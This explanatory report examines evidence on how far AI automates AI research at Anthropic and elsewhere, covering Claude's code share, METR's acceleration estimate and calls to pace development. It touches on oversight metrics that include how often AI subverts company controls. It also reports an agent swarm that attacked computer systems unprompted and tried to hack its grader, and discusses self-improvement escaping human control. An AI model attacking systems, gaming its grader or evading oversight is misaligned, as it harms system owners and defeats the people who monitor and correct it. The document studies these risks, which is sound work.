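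Cotra applied the same scale to AI production, which includes the chip factories, their equipment, the power plants and everything else needed to make and run AI systems. This brings the total to six milestones. A company could fully automate its research and still depend on people to build its chips.

### Five levels of control

*The Last AI Built by Humans*, a 10 September 2026 paper by 35 Chinese researchers, ranks systems by which decisions the AI makes. The Rundown AI's *Chinese researchers outline AI that can build its successors* (2026) describes the paper's five levels. At Level 1, AI carries out upgrades that people designed. At Level 2, it diagnoses its own weaknesses and decides how to fix them. At Levels 3 and 4, it also decides what the model learns next and how it adapts once in use. At Level 5, it can redesign the improvement process itself.

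The researchers, some of them at ByteDance, Tsinghua University and Shanghai AI Lab, present self-improvement mainly as a goal. Live Science's *Could AI ever build itself?* reports that they hope it will limit the rising cost of developing models. They expect the fastest progress in coding, where tests can check a change immediately, and slower progress in robotics, science and medicine.

The researchers sorted 491 existing papers into the levels and placed 75.4 per cent at Levels 1 and 2, and 5.9 per cent, or about 29 papers, at Level 5. A system can redesign its improvement process once, on a small task, and gain very little, so a Level 5 rating does not imply runaway self-improvement. Hyperagents, the successor to the Darwin Gödel Machine that could rewrite its own improvement procedure, seems to fit Level 5, but its head start nearly disappeared when the agents kept running. The researchers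 treat lasting gains over several generations of models as an open problem.

Level 5 also allows people to stay involved by setting the objectives, protecting the evaluations, controlling access to computing and vetoing a release. *The Last AI Built by Humans* therefore addresses a different question from Cotra's, because an AI could redesign its own training under close supervision and still be useless without its supervisors.

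*Recursive Self-Improvement in Physical AI* (2026), another academic paper, grades the evidence for a claim of self-improvement from L0 to L3 and records human involvement separately. At L0 a system adapts only within one task, at L1 it keeps what it learned, and at L2 it changes its own method of improvement and keeps using the new method. L3 requires a controlled comparison showing that the new method improves later learning. A closely supervised system can therefore reach L3, and working without supervision does not by itself raise a system's level.

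*How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) reserves "autonomous recursive self-improvement" for AI that does much of the work of generating, evaluating and implementing successive improvements, with limited human direction. It says that more AI participation does not demonstrate such a process, and that anyone who claims one should specify how much people are involved and where. A figure for the share of code written by AI neither demonstrates such a process nor specifies human involvement.

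### The European code and the proposed metrics

The European Union's voluntary code of practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, lists automated AI research and development and self-improvement as separate capabilities that developers of the most advanced models should consider when identifying systemic risks. It also lists AI that autonomously creates or improves other AI as a possible source of loss of control. The code sets no threshold for automated AI research. Developers define their own risk tiers, including the wording of any such threshold.

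A regulator checking a company's position would need data that companies seldom publish. In March 2026 Chan and colleagues proposed 14 metrics for this purpose. They argued that benchmarks mostly test software engineering and leave out the choice of research ideas. Benchmarks also can't show whether automation speeds up safety research as much as it speeds up capabilities, or whether people can still follow the work.

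One of the metrics is how researchers divide their time. If they cut coding from 16 hours of a 40-hour week to two and spend the other 14 reviewing AI's work, their work has changed but they are still heavily involved. If reviewing time falls as well, the company may be supervising less. Another metric is the capital share, the part of research spending that goes on computing and other capital rather than on people. A company that spends $900 million on chips and $100 million on staff has a capital share of 90 per cent. The share rises when AI replaces employees, but also when the company buys more chips, so it means little without headcount figures.

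Other metrics concern oversight directly, such as how far the company uses AI in high-stakes decisions, what its AI systems have permission to do, how often they subvert the company's controls, and how many of their errors reviewers miss. Chan and colleagues were particularly interested in combinations of metrics. For example, growing use of AI in important decisions would be more worrying if defects in its work were also rising.

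They wanted companies to compare how much they had automated safety research and capabilities research, because safety is harder to measure and so may be harder to speed up. They suggested that governments set up confidential reporting, perhaps publishing only industry totals, and that outside groups estimate headcount and computing use from public sources.

### One company under every definition

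Imagine a company where AI writes 90 per cent of the code and people choose every experiment. These two facts alone settle few of the definitions, so suppose also that:

- the company now makes 100 units of progress a year;
- without AI, its staff would make 50;
- without its software engineers, its researchers would instruct the agents themselves and make 70;
- without any technical staff, the agents would finish the planned experiments and then get stuck, so progress would fall to zero.

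| Definition | Does the company meet it? | What the definition would miss |
|---|---|---|
| Automated Coder | Yes, since 70 is more than 50 | Progress still depends entirely on the researchers |
| Superhuman coder | Unclear, since it depends on the number and speed of the agents | Whether the experiments are worth running |
| Superhuman AI Researcher | No, since the agents alone make no progress | A doubled pace with people in charge |
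| Top-Expert-Dominating AI | No | Automated AI research that comes before other automated office work |
| Adequacy | No | How fast the AI works, since any progress counts |
| Parity | No, since losing the people costs 100 and losing the AI costs 50 | Important tasks at which people are still better |
| Cotra's 25 per cent test | No, since progress falls by 100 per cent | A doubled pace with people in charge |
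| Supremacy | No | Nearly everything that happens before people become a hindrance |
| The five levels | Level 1, or Level 2 if the AI also decides how to fix its own weaknesses | The size and speed of the gains |
| Autonomous recursive self-improvement | No, since people direct every round | Large gains from a loop that people direct |
| The EU code | It has no threshold to meet | The point at which anyone has to act |
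| The proposed metrics | They have no threshold either, but would show people coding less and still deciding | What the AI could do if the company let it |

AI has doubled this company's pace, which might meet the speed part of Anthropic's threshold. But the company fails every test that involves replacing its researchers, which is the gap METR had pointed out in Anthropic's staff survey.

With one assumption changed, people still choose every experiment, but only because the company prefers it, and the agents would choose nearly as well. Without its technical staff, the company would make 80 units of progress. It has therefore reached adequacy and parity and passed Cotra's 25 per cent test. It also has a Superhuman AI Researcher, unless the world's best researchers could make more than 80 units without AI.

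An outside observer sees no change in the share of AI-written code, the researchers' timesheets, the capital share or the level on the Chinese scale. No company will dismiss its staff to find out which case it is in, and Cotra points out that nobody would bother to hand research over to AI that was only just adequate. A company could instead give agents a small computing budget for several months, let them choose their own experiments, and compare their results with those of a human team with the same budget and AI tools.

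## Anthropic's June 2026 report that Claude writes most of its code

AI companies hold most of the evidence about how far AI has taken over AI research. In early June 2026, Anthropic released an unusual amount of its evidence in *When AI builds itself*, a report by Marina Favaro and Jack Clark of the Anthropic Institute, the company's in-house research group. The report covers both engineering and research, and nearly all its new figures come from Anthropic's own records, tests and staff. Claude models graded some of the results.

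### The code figures

The best-known figure is that Claude wrote more than 80 per cent of the code merged at Anthropic as of May 2026. It counts only lines that reached the production codebase and that the company's records could attribute to Claude. Anthropic's leaders had previously said 90 per cent or more, but that included scripts and experimental code. Anthropic called the lower figure conservative because its records miss some of Claude's lines and because the lines not attributed to Claude include automatically generated files. The figure partly meets Ryan Greenblatt's 2025 request for a precisely defined one.

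The second figure is that engineers were merging eight times as much code. The report's introduction gives the baseline as 2021 to 2025, but the body gives it as 2024. These can't both be exactly right, because output per engineer was flat until the end of 2024 and then began to rise, so including 2025 would make the increase smaller. Anthropic warned that the eightfold rise was "almost certainly an overstatement" of the productivity gain, since it measures the quantity of code and not its quality. It also said that it does not reward staff for writing more lines.

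Kwa's central estimate of the uplift behind this figure is about 2.5. Kwa also looked at how quickly the increase came. The table applies Kwa's simplest formula to each quarter, assuming that coding took half of researchers' time before AI. The last column also assumes that AI writes 1.83 times as many lines of code as a person for the same job, a rough estimate from METR's 2025 trial.

| Quarter | Code per person, compared with 2021–2024 | Implied uplift | Implied uplift if AI's code is longer |
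|---|---|---|---|
| October to December 2025 | 2.5 times | 1.6 | 1.2 |
| January to March 2026 | 5.8 times | 2.4 | 1.8 |
| April to June 2026 | 8 times | 2.8 | 2.1 |

Kwa doubts that longer code explains much of the increase during 2026. AI already wrote most of the code by the end of 2025, and newer models did not seem much wordier than older ones.

In April 2026 Anthropic had said that AI was still well short of doubling the pace of its progress. That is compatible with Kwa's estimate, since by the formula Kwa takes from Greenblatt, AI would double the pace only once it made researchers about 3.5 times as productive. Kwa did not find this reassuring. If computing power grew eightfold over two years while AI made researchers 3.5 times as productive, research would go about five times as fast, but AI would account for only a doubling. The rest would come from the extra computing power, which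 doesn't count towards Anthropic's threshold.

### The staff poll

In March 2026 Anthropic asked 130 people from its research teams how much they produced with Claude Mythos Preview compared with having no AI models, on the kinds of projects they would have been working on anyway. The median answer was about four times as much. Asking only about those kinds of projects strengthens the poll, because it excludes projects people took on only because AI made them easy.

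Anthropic expected the true figure to be somewhat lower. It noted that many respondents might not have thought carefully about biases, and cited METR's finding that developers overestimate how much AI helps them. Code output gives another reason for doubt. People were merging 5.8 times as much code that quarter, which in Kwa's model implies an uplift of about 2.4 from coding. For the uplift to reach 4, AI would also have had to make them nearly three times as productive at everything else, including deciding what to try and making sense of the results.

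Technical workers elsewhere reported much smaller gains. Respondents to METR's survey estimated that AI had multiplied the value of their work by 1.3 in March 2025 and by 2 in March 2026, and they forecast 2.5 for March 2027. Anthropic's median was well above even that forecast. Part of the gap may be real, since Anthropic's staff had early access to a stronger model. Part may also come from the measures used, since value is a stricter measure than output.

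In the Redwood Research post *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive*, Greenblatt considers what a literal fourfold uplift would mean. On one reading, Anthropic would value its AI as much as having every technical employee do four hours of work in each hour. Greenblatt wrote that if this were true, he would expect powerful AI much sooner. He also complained that Anthropic had not made clear what it meant by productivity or how much it believed the figure.

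Some of Claude's work is work that people would not have done otherwise. In April 2026 it produced more than 800 fixes that cut one class of errors by a factor of a thousand. The engineer in charge estimated that the job would have taken a person four years. Since nobody would have spent that long on it, the fixes were worth less to Anthropic than four years of an engineer's time.

### Whether the code works

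Anthropic also measured how often Claude Code completed a user's task without needing correction. On the most open-ended problems, where the engineer did not know what the answer would look like, the success rate rose from about 26 per cent to 76 per cent in the six months to May 2026. In one case, a routine upgrade began crashing tens of thousands of training jobs. An engineer gave Claude access to the cluster and very little explanation, and in about two hours it found the debugging setting responsible and confirmed a fix. Anthropic said the work would normally take two to three days.

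A Claude model graded whether each session succeeded, so the success rate depends on its grading as well as on the work. The mix of tasks also changes from month to month.

Many staff, though not all, thought that in late 2025 Claude's code was harder for other engineers to understand and build on than code written by people, but that it was now about as easy. Claude also reviews every proposed change before it can enter the codebase. Anthropic ran this review on old changes and found that it would have caught about a third of the bugs that human engineers had missed and that later caused failures of the claude.ai website. Human review had become a bottleneck because there was so much more code to read.

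### Experiments

Claude's results were strongest on experiments where people had set the goal. In the test where a model has to speed up a small training program, the average speedup rose from about 3 times with Claude Opus 4 in May 2025 to about 52 times with Mythos Preview in April 2026.

Anthropic cautioned against assuming that Claude could speed up real training 52-fold, because the gain depends on how inefficient the starting program is. Code that engineers have already tuned has much less room for improvement. The test is better for comparing models with one another and with a person on the same task. In eleven months, Claude went from slightly below the fourfold speed-up a skilled person achieves to far above it.

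In the project on weak and strong models, agents had more freedom. The aim was to train a strong model using only a weaker model's supervision. The score is the share a method closes of the gap between the weak model's own performance and the strong model's performance after training on correct answers. OpenAI's PostTrainBench Lite also measures the share of a gap closed. Two human researchers closed about 23 per cent of the gap in roughly a week. The agents closed 97 per cent in a total of 800 hours, using about $18,000 of computing.

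The agents had much more working time than the people did. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code*, nine agents worked in parallel, for about 89 hours each. Two people working 40-hour weeks would have put in about 80 hours between them. The result is still very good for a company, which can buy more agent-hours far more easily than it can hire researchers. But the problem suited agents because a clear score showed whether each idea had worked, and their method did not transfer cleanly to full-scale models.

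### Choosing the next step

Anthropic's most direct test of research judgment used sessions from January to March 2026 in which its researchers worked with Claude on open-ended problems, such as finding out why a model scored badly on a benchmark. The team found 129 moments when the researcher took a detour that set the work back. They showed various Claude models the session up to that point and asked for the next step. Another Claude model, with access to the session's outcome, then judged whether each suggestion was better than what the researcher had done.

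Claude Opus 4.5, the best model in November 2025, beat the human choice 51 per cent of the time. Mythos Preview beat it 64 per cent of the time in April 2026. With 129 moments, each figure has a margin of error of 8 or 9 percentage points, so the improvement is probably real but its size is uncertain.

The team had picked moments when the researcher chose badly, so these figures do not mean that Claude chose better than researchers in general. Anthropic said so, and reported a second test in a footnote. On 127 moments when the researcher had made a strong choice, the judge preferred the models' suggestions only about 20 per cent of the time, which also suggests that it did not simply favour AI.

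Claude won 64 per cent of the time when the researcher was about to go wrong and 20 per cent when the researcher was about to choose well. At those rates, it would win more than half of all decisions only if more than about 68 per cent of the researchers' choices were mistakes. Anthropic did not publish how often its researchers go wrong, and ordinary decisions may resemble neither sample. But unless researchers are wrong most of the time, these results suggest that they were still better judges than Claude overall. Claude could still be useful as a second opinion if researchers could tell when to take its advice.

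### Whether judgment is what matters

Anthropic acknowledged that people still choose which problems to work on, and that if this choice matters most, Claude is a capable assistant that could not drive progress alone.

Anthropic argues that AI rarely advances through sudden insights. Ideas such as the Transformer, the design that all leading language models use, come years apart. In between, researchers make a model bigger, see what breaks, fix it and try again, and Claude is good at this kind of work. Anthropic then describes two scenarios. In the cautious one, Claude never acquires good research judgment, but people can spend most of their time setting directions, which is a small part of the work, so each of them steers far more research. In the bolder one, judgment is another ability that AI lacks at first and later acquires, as happened with explaining jokes and solving linguistic riddles.

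The cautious version is fairly convincing. If setting directions is 5 per cent of the work and AI does the rest instantly, Amdahl's law allows research to go up to 20 times as fast with enough chips. Robin Hanson had thought that progress depends on thousands of small insights, and took this as a reason to doubt that one team could race ahead. Anthropic has a similar view of progress but reaches nearly the opposite conclusion, because it expects AI to supply the small insights in bulk.

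The argument has a gap, though, because a few choices can account for most of the gains in research even if most of the steps are routine. As experiments take less of people's time, choosing the right ones becomes more important, because they still use chips. Anthropic reported that its staff already had far more ideas and projects than they could pursue, as one would expect if judgment were becoming the bottleneck. The bolder version of the argument rests mainly on the test with 129 moments and on analogies with other skills.

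### Three futures and a conditional pause

Anthropic described three ways things could go:

- **Progress stalls.** More computing and data might stop bringing better judgment, or the supply of chips and electricity might run short. Even so, existing models would change a great deal as more companies adopted them. Anthropic thought this future unlikely, because no capability it measured had begun to level off.
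- **Gains compound, with people in charge.** AI does most of the development while people set directions and judge results. A company of 100 people might do the work of 10,000 or even 100,000. Anthropic thought this was where its evidence pointed.
- **AI builds its own successors.** The pace then depends on computing power and on how quickly AI finds more efficient methods, and people mostly check the work. Small flaws in today's models might compound from one generation to the next until people lose control, or capable and well-aligned models might solve problems that people have not.

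The second of these futures corresponds roughly to rungs 4 and 5 of the ladder, and only the last requires full automation. Anthropic wrote that it lacked good intuitions about what that world would look like.

Anthropic said it would be good for the world to have the option of slowing or temporarily pausing AI development. It expected to take part if other developers at or near the frontier did so too, in a way that everyone could verify. Several well-funded companies in several countries would have to stop under the same conditions and agree on what starts a pause, what ends it and who decides.

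The hardest part of a pause is verifying it. A training run is much easier to hide than a missile silo, and a company that secretly carried on could take the lead. Anthropic pointed to nuclear arms treaties as evidence that verification is possible, but said those took decades to build and there would not be that much time with AI. It added that one company pausing alone would mostly change who was in front. In the report, Anthropic therefore promised to work on the conditions for a pause but did not commit to stopping.

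### How the press read it

The warning got at least as much attention as the productivity figures. Axios' *Anthropic warns AI could soon help build its own successors* opened with the prospect of AI advancing itself without people. Clark told Axios that the main story was that AI progress would speed up, and that Anthropic wanted lawmakers to know about it early. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic warns AI could soon build itself without human involvement*, also led with the warning. Anthropic wanted the option of a pause, but Fortune's headline described it as urging "a global pause on development", though the article gave the conditions.

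The Next Web began with an engineer who had not written any code for five months, then covered the productivity figures and, later, the pause. It reported the rise from 51 to 64 per cent as a comparison with researchers "at difficult junctures", but did not say that the researchers had gone wrong at each of them, and it left out the 20 per cent result. The Decoder was more sceptical, reporting that code output was surging but the real productivity gain was unclear.

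Enterprise DNA, a business site, told managers that Anthropic's engineers were "shipping 8x more" and that companies would get more of this increase by training staff to use AI well. The site also took the warning seriously, but it treated the eightfold rise as a gain other companies could copy, even though Anthropic had said the figure overstated its own gain.

In its headline, The Information described Anthropic as sounding an alarm, but in its first sentence it wrote that the company had "boasted" about the 80 per cent. It also described excitement in Silicon Valley about self-improving AI. OpenAI had sponsored a conference on the subject the month before, and a start-up called Recursive Superintelligence had raised $650 million.

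The report's timing raised suspicions of marketing. Anthropic had filed confidential papers for its share sale the week before, and Nolan reported that some unnamed observers wondered whether the report was meant to stir up hype. Nolan also noted that David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, had earlier accused the company of pursuing a "regulatory capture agenda" to slow its rivals, which Anthropic denies. The Next Web left open whether the report was "principled transparency or strategic positioning". A commercial motive would be a reason for outsiders to check the figures, but it would not explain why Anthropic published the 20 per cent result.

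### "We Must Pace the Frontier"

Dario Amodei went further on 12 September 2026, when he called for AI development to slow down. Slashdot's *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei Calls For AI Slowdown* (2026) carries a New York Times report that his 3,800-word essay came days after an employee had resigned over safety concerns. His first reason for slowing down was AI's part in building AI, whereas he had made his 2025 forecast about AI writing 90 per cent of code in answer to a question about jobs.

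Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, wrote that AI had been advancing "drastically faster" since roughly that summer, mainly because it was increasingly able to build the next generation of AI. He called this recursive self-improvement and said it was "starting to happen" across the industry. In June, Anthropic had reserved the term for full autonomy, but Amodei used it for a process that still involved people. The tone changed from June to September partly because the definition changed, although Amodei also thought that progress had sped up.

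His second reason was an incident involving OpenAI and the AI company Hugging Face, in which a swarm of AI agents attacked computer systems without being asked to and tried to hack the program grading them. The damage was small, but Amodei feared that within 6 to 12 months a more capable swarm with similar aims could take over a large share of the internet's computers, causing perhaps hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. The two reasons are connected because faster progress leaves less time to fix such behaviour before models become more dangerous.

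He proposed three steps:

1. Each leading company gives outside evaluators ongoing access similar to an employee's, so that they can check its safety practices and its training as well as finished models. Anthropic committed to this whatever others did.
2. Companies in democratic countries agree on safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress. Some of this could be legally difficult and would need government support.
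3. Democratic governments try to reach agreements with authoritarian ones, as far as they can verify compliance.

Amodei used "pacing" to mean that companies would keep training models but take enough time to make each one safe, and that outsiders would confirm they had. He thought the 2023 calls for a pause had made little sense because researchers could not have learned much about the dangers from the weak models of the time. He compared studying those models to studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. With current models, he argued, an extra year or two could greatly reduce the risk.

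The proposal had support inside the industry. Sam Altman of OpenAI and Elon Musk both responded favourably. 80,000 Hours' *What the hell happened with AGI timelines in 2026?* also lists a statement, signed by more than 1,350 employees of leading AI companies, calling for an international effort to develop tools to manage the speed of AI development.

In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) agreed with Amodei that commercial racing makes the risks worse, but objected to letting the industry regulate itself. Karpf pointed out that Anthropic was winning the race, preparing to sell shares and telling investors about a possible $30 trillion market. This objection holds even if Amodei is sincere, because the leading companies could negotiate limits that suit themselves, and only the first of Amodei's steps was within Anthropic's power. In November, Amodei (2026) proposed principles for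 AI legislation in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* and described voluntary actions that Anthropic had taken towards them.

### How much research Claude leads

Five days after the first essay, Anthropic published figures that come closer to measuring research judgment than lines of code do. *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* covers how much AI research AI systems do, how well people oversee the company's AI agents, and how the company divides its computing power. All three overlap with the metrics Chan and colleagues proposed in March.

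Campbell (2026) reported in *Anthropic says Claude 'leads' 26 percent of its AI R&D work* that Claude "leads" 26 per cent of Anthropic's AI research and development. Claude did none of the work fully autonomously, according to EconoTimes' *Claude Rated “Lead” for 26% of Anthropic R&D Work; None Fully Autonomous*. Wheatley (2026) explains in *Anthropic details practical metrics to help monitor the speed of AI development* that the company distinguishes AI that collaborates with people from AI that leads, meaning it makes more of the consequential decisions, such as the direction of research.

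Claude wrote 80 per cent of the code but led 26 per cent of the work, as one would expect if AI had taken over writing programs long before it took over deciding what they should do. The two figures measure different things, however, so the difference between them is meaningless. Claude may also lead mostly on smaller or more routine projects, in which case it would make less than a quarter of the important decisions. The 26 per cent figure suggests that AI was working on rung 4 of the ladder as part of the company's normal research, and perhaps making some of the choices on rung 5, but it rules out rung 6.

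EconoTimes reports that in October Ben Horowitz, co-founder of the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz, also thought that four conditions for models to build improved successors were still unmet.

Oversight matters more as agents hand work to other agents. Wheatley describes agents that each delegate dozens of tasks, which makes their work harder for a person to follow. One Anthropic employee quoted in the June report said of days when everything broke, "I have no idea what I've been up to anymore". Anthropic measures computing power because it is the main input to AI development and among the easiest for outsiders to verify. Measuring it could help enforce an agreement to slow down.

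Anthropic said it planned to have evaluators from several organisations monitor these figures, with access comparable to that of its own risk teams. Until they begin, the 26 per cent figure is Anthropic's rating of its own work. Anthropic also expected the numbers to change if companies agreed to slow down.

An agreement would need a measure to set limits by, and OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, suggested pretraining loss, which measures how well a model predicts text before post-training. Kaplan (2026), Anthropic's chief science officer, welcomed the idea in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* and wrote that "we must avoid recursive self-improvement without human oversight". But he noted that pretraining loss does not account for reinforcement learning, the stage that teaches models to write code and solve scientific problems. A company could therefore stay within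 a limit on loss while its models kept getting better at AI research.

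## METR's measurement of faster progress at Anthropic

The figures Anthropic published in June and September 2026 were self-reported. On 5 November, after eleven weeks of access to the company's internal data, METR published an outside estimate. It found that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as before, and guessed that AI caused about 80 per cent of the increase. Earlier that week Anthropic had told investors that it "may imminently meet" its threshold for dramatic acceleration.

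### Eleven weeks inside the company

METR worked on its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) from 12 August to 29 October. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), the work took the equivalent of about two and a half full-time METR employees and included about fifteen interviews with Anthropic staff. METR accepted no payment, but Anthropic supplied free tokens, which METR used mostly to analyse data.

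The team saw benchmark scores for unreleased models, measurements from pretraining and reinforcement learning, the computing power used for each, headcounts, staff surveys and forecasts for a future model. Brinsa writes that this was more than METR had expected, though Anthropic could refuse individual requests. METR did not ask to try the unreleased models itself, so it relied on Anthropic's own scores. One of the most useful details was the date each model became available to most Anthropic employees. A model that is never released can still help build the next one, and the date allows it to be placed on the same timeline as publicly known models.

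METR decided on its own methods and conclusions, but Anthropic could remove any non-public information from the text. METR reports that Anthropic removed a majority of the evidence METR had found most informative. METR was free to disclose this and listed which kinds of evidence it could and could not discuss. Anthropic said it made the redactions to withhold information that could speed up other AI developers. Sam McCandlish, the co-founder responsible for the company's scaling policy, wrote on X that many of METR's conclusions matched his own, and acknowledged that the redactions made them harder to check. METR said readers had to rely on its judgment "much more than would be ideal".

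Seeing all the evidence would not have settled the matter either, because much of the redacted material had several plausible interpretations and researchers at both organisations were very unsure how to combine it.

### The capability index

The public part of the case depends mainly on AECI, Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. The original index, designed by the research group Epoch AI, combines many benchmarks into one score. A single benchmark can't track several years of progress, because early models score close to zero on it and later ones close to 100 per cent. The index estimates at the same time how hard each benchmark is and how capable each model is, so models can be compared even if they took different tests.

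METR compared how fast Anthropic's scores rose before and after October 2025. In its main analysis, the later rate was 1.9 times the earlier one, with a 95 per cent confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. The later line on METR's graph rises by about 29 points a year, which implies a rise of about 15 points a year before October 2025.

The interval understates the uncertainty. Brinsa explains that it covers errors in each model's score, but not the choice of which models to include. The index also depends on an assumption about how task difficulty is distributed, which affects how much improvement a point represents. When METR varied this assumption, the estimate ranged from 1.1 to 2.9, and most of the alternatives fitted the data about equally well. The benchmark scores alone are therefore compatible with anything from almost no change in pace to nearly a tripling.

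The estimate for models from all developers was 1.4. METR offered two explanations for the gap. Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, which would make the later rise look steeper than it was. Or Anthropic may tune its models to benchmarks less than other developers do, which would make comparisons between developers misleading.

METR also drew on the evidence it could not publish. Most of the team concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. They wrote that they would not have been surprised by a speedup closer to 1.3 or 3 times.

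The index measures success on well-specified tasks, which have clear answers, and this can overstate how useful a model is. In March 2026 METR reported in its *Notes*, a series of short research updates, that project maintainers would have rejected about half of the AI-written changes that passed the tests in SWE-bench Verified. Scripps News' *Anthropic is reportedly rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (2026), which carries an Associated Press report, summarised the finding more broadly, as Anthropic developing its systems around twice as quickly as a year earlier.

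### A jump or a lasting change

Claude Mythos Preview, the first model in a new class above Anthropic's Opus models, scored much higher than its predecessors. A single jump like this can make a line through the later points steeper even if progress before and after it was no faster than usual.

Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, accepts that the released models alone could support this reading, but thinks the unreleased models rule it out because they kept up the faster pace after Mythos. The unreleased models also raised the estimate, which Anthropic had put at about 1.7 in an earlier safety report.

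A jump combined with a faster rate afterwards is harder to rule out. *dprkay's Shortform* (2026) redrew METR's graph in several ways and found that a jump at Mythos followed by a rate 1.63 times the earlier one also fit the points quite well. On this reading, progress did speed up, but by less than METR's main figure.

### How much of it AI caused

METR was confident that faster growth in training compute did not explain the change. It thought that factors other than AI probably played a large part in late 2025, when the pace first picked up, but that AI accounted for most of the increase by October 2026. The figure of about 80 per cent is a subjective guess, and METR called it substantially uncertain. Anthropic's staff disagreed about how much of the increase came from AI.

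Judging by the interviews, AI may have sped up progress by letting staff test more ideas. According to Brinsa, one researcher said that testing an idea used to take a day or two of coding, so some experiments were never run, and that staff tried many more with AI. Another thought hiring was probably the biggest factor. Staff also described early signs of AI working more autonomously in some parts of model training, but METR's account is mainly about AI helping people.

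Staff who voted by emoji in informal Slack polls estimated, on average, that the best internal model made them about 12 times as fast at their own work. METR treated these estimates as very loose evidence.

A pace of 2, with AI responsible for 80 per cent of the increase, implies a pace of about 1.2 without AI. AI was therefore making Anthropic about 1.7 times as fast (2 divided by 1.2), the same figure that the AI Futures Project used in its November forecast. This is somewhat less than a doubling due to AI, although the company can also count progress it expects under its threshold.

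The estimate was higher than many specialists had expected. Mowshowitz notes that Ryan Greenblatt had predicted a speed-up of only 1.15x to 1.3x for the year, and that METR's own team had not expected a substantial one. This makes it less likely that the estimate reflects confirmation bias.

### From a doubled pace to a tenfold uplift

Cotra inferred from the assessment that Anthropic's researchers must be working perhaps ten times as fast as they would without AI. Cotra works at METR but had no part in the assessment and did not see the redacted evidence.

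The first concerns methods. Suppose the computing power used for training grows at a rate *c* and the efficiency of methods at a rate *a*. Capability is the product of the two, so it grows at *c* + *a*. To double this while computing power keeps to its usual rate, methods have to grow at 2(*c* + *a*) − *c*, which is 2*a* + *c*. Dividing by their old rate gives

speed-up of methods = 2 + *c*/*a*

Methods have to improve three times as fast if computing and methods normally contribute equally, or 2.5 times as fast if methods normally contribute twice as much as computing. Cotra thinks 2.5 to 3 is reasonable, but widens the range to 2 to 3 because both the size of the acceleration and AI's share of it are uncertain.

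The second step is to calculate how much research labour would produce that two- to threefold speed-up. If labour and computing for experiments matter equally, and computing follows its earlier trend, labour has to rise by the square of the speed-up, or four to nine times.

The third step accounts for ideas getting harder to find. Before AI contributed much, companies compensated for this by hiring more people and buying more chips, which kept progress steady. At the faster pace, hiring no longer makes up the difference, so AI has to supply more and more labour to sustain that pace. After several months, the uplift must be higher than at the start. If the next improvement has become a quarter harder to find than it would have been by now at the old pace, a factor of 2.5 becomes about 3.1, and its square rises from about 6 to about 10.

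An uplift of ten does more than having ten times as many staff would, because ten people rarely get ten times as much done as one. Cotra compares it to each researcher living through ten days for every day that passes outside, so that everything they do, including thinking and reading, is ten times as fast.

Several of these assumptions could be wrong. The table tests two of them, the acceleration itself and what happens to computing for experiments. It assumes that AI caused 80 per cent of the increase in pace, that computing and methods normally contribute equally, and that labour and experiments matter equally. It leaves out the third step.

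| Pace compared with before | Uplift needed if experiment computing stays on its old path | Uplift needed if experiment computing grows in step with labour |
|---|---|---|
| 1.1 (lowest of METR's analyses) | 1.3 | 1.2 |
| 1.4 (all developers' models) | 2.7 | 1.6 |
| 1.9 (main analysis) | 6 | 2.4 |
| 2.9 (highest of METR's analyses) | 16 | 4 |

METR's main estimate implies an uplift of 6, which is within Cotra's range for the second step. A pace of 1.4 implies an uplift of 2.7, close to the 2.5 that Kwa estimated from the amount of code at Anthropic. The paces that METR could not rule out are therefore consistent with both a researcher who has a good assistant and a researcher in Cotra's time warp.

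The answer also depends on the balance between labour and experiments, which nobody has measured well. In Greenblatt's formula, where labour counts for slightly more than half, methods improve 2.5 times as fast with an uplift of about 5 instead of 6. If labour counts for only a third, the uplift needed is about 16.

Cotra was surprised by how closely the estimate of ten matched the Slack polls. The match deserves little weight because self-reports like these have overstated AI's effect before. A researcher may also become 12 times as fast at the tasks AI is good at but spend the rest of the week on tasks where it helps very little.

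### The sceptics' case

The best argument against METR's interpretation comes from the blogger nostalgebraist, who accepts that Anthropic sped up but gives a different reason. The argument appears in *nostalgebraist's Shortform* (a page begun in 2024) and starts from the public version of the index.

In the second half of 2024, the best scores in the industry began to rise about twice as fast. Reasoning models arrived at the same time, which companies train by reinforcement learning to work through a problem at length before answering. nostalgebraist looked at each company separately and found that the change came from OpenAI. Anthropic's models showed no speedup that year, but they showed one of about the same size in late 2025. If AI assistance had added to the effect of reasoning training, one would expect some company to have sped up twice and to be moving at four times its original rate,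 but these two companies each sped up only once.

So Anthropic may have learned to do what OpenAI had done a year earlier. Nobody credited coding agents with OpenAI's 2024 speed-up, because the agents of that time were too weak. OpenAI's scores kept rising at the new rate afterwards, so a faster pace can last without much help from AI. This explanation also fits METR's lower estimate of 1.4 for all developers, since the industry's earlier progress already included OpenAI's speed-up.

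METR agrees with nostalgebraist that factors other than AI were important in late 2025, but it credits AI with sustaining the pace through 2026. Its reasons for crediting AI are among the things it could not publish. On the public evidence alone, nostalgebraist's explanation is about as plausible as METR's.

Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, objects instead that METR ruled out faster growth only in the computing power used for *training*, while researchers also need chips for experiments. If AI lets them produce several times as many ideas, a sensible company will buy or reassign enough chips to test them. Tadepalli uses Greenblatt's formula, in which progress in methods depends on labour to the power 0.55 and experiment computing to the power 0.45. If both grow by the same factor, labour accounts for 55 per cent of the result. Applying that share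 to METR's 80 per cent attributes about 44 per cent of the acceleration to AI.

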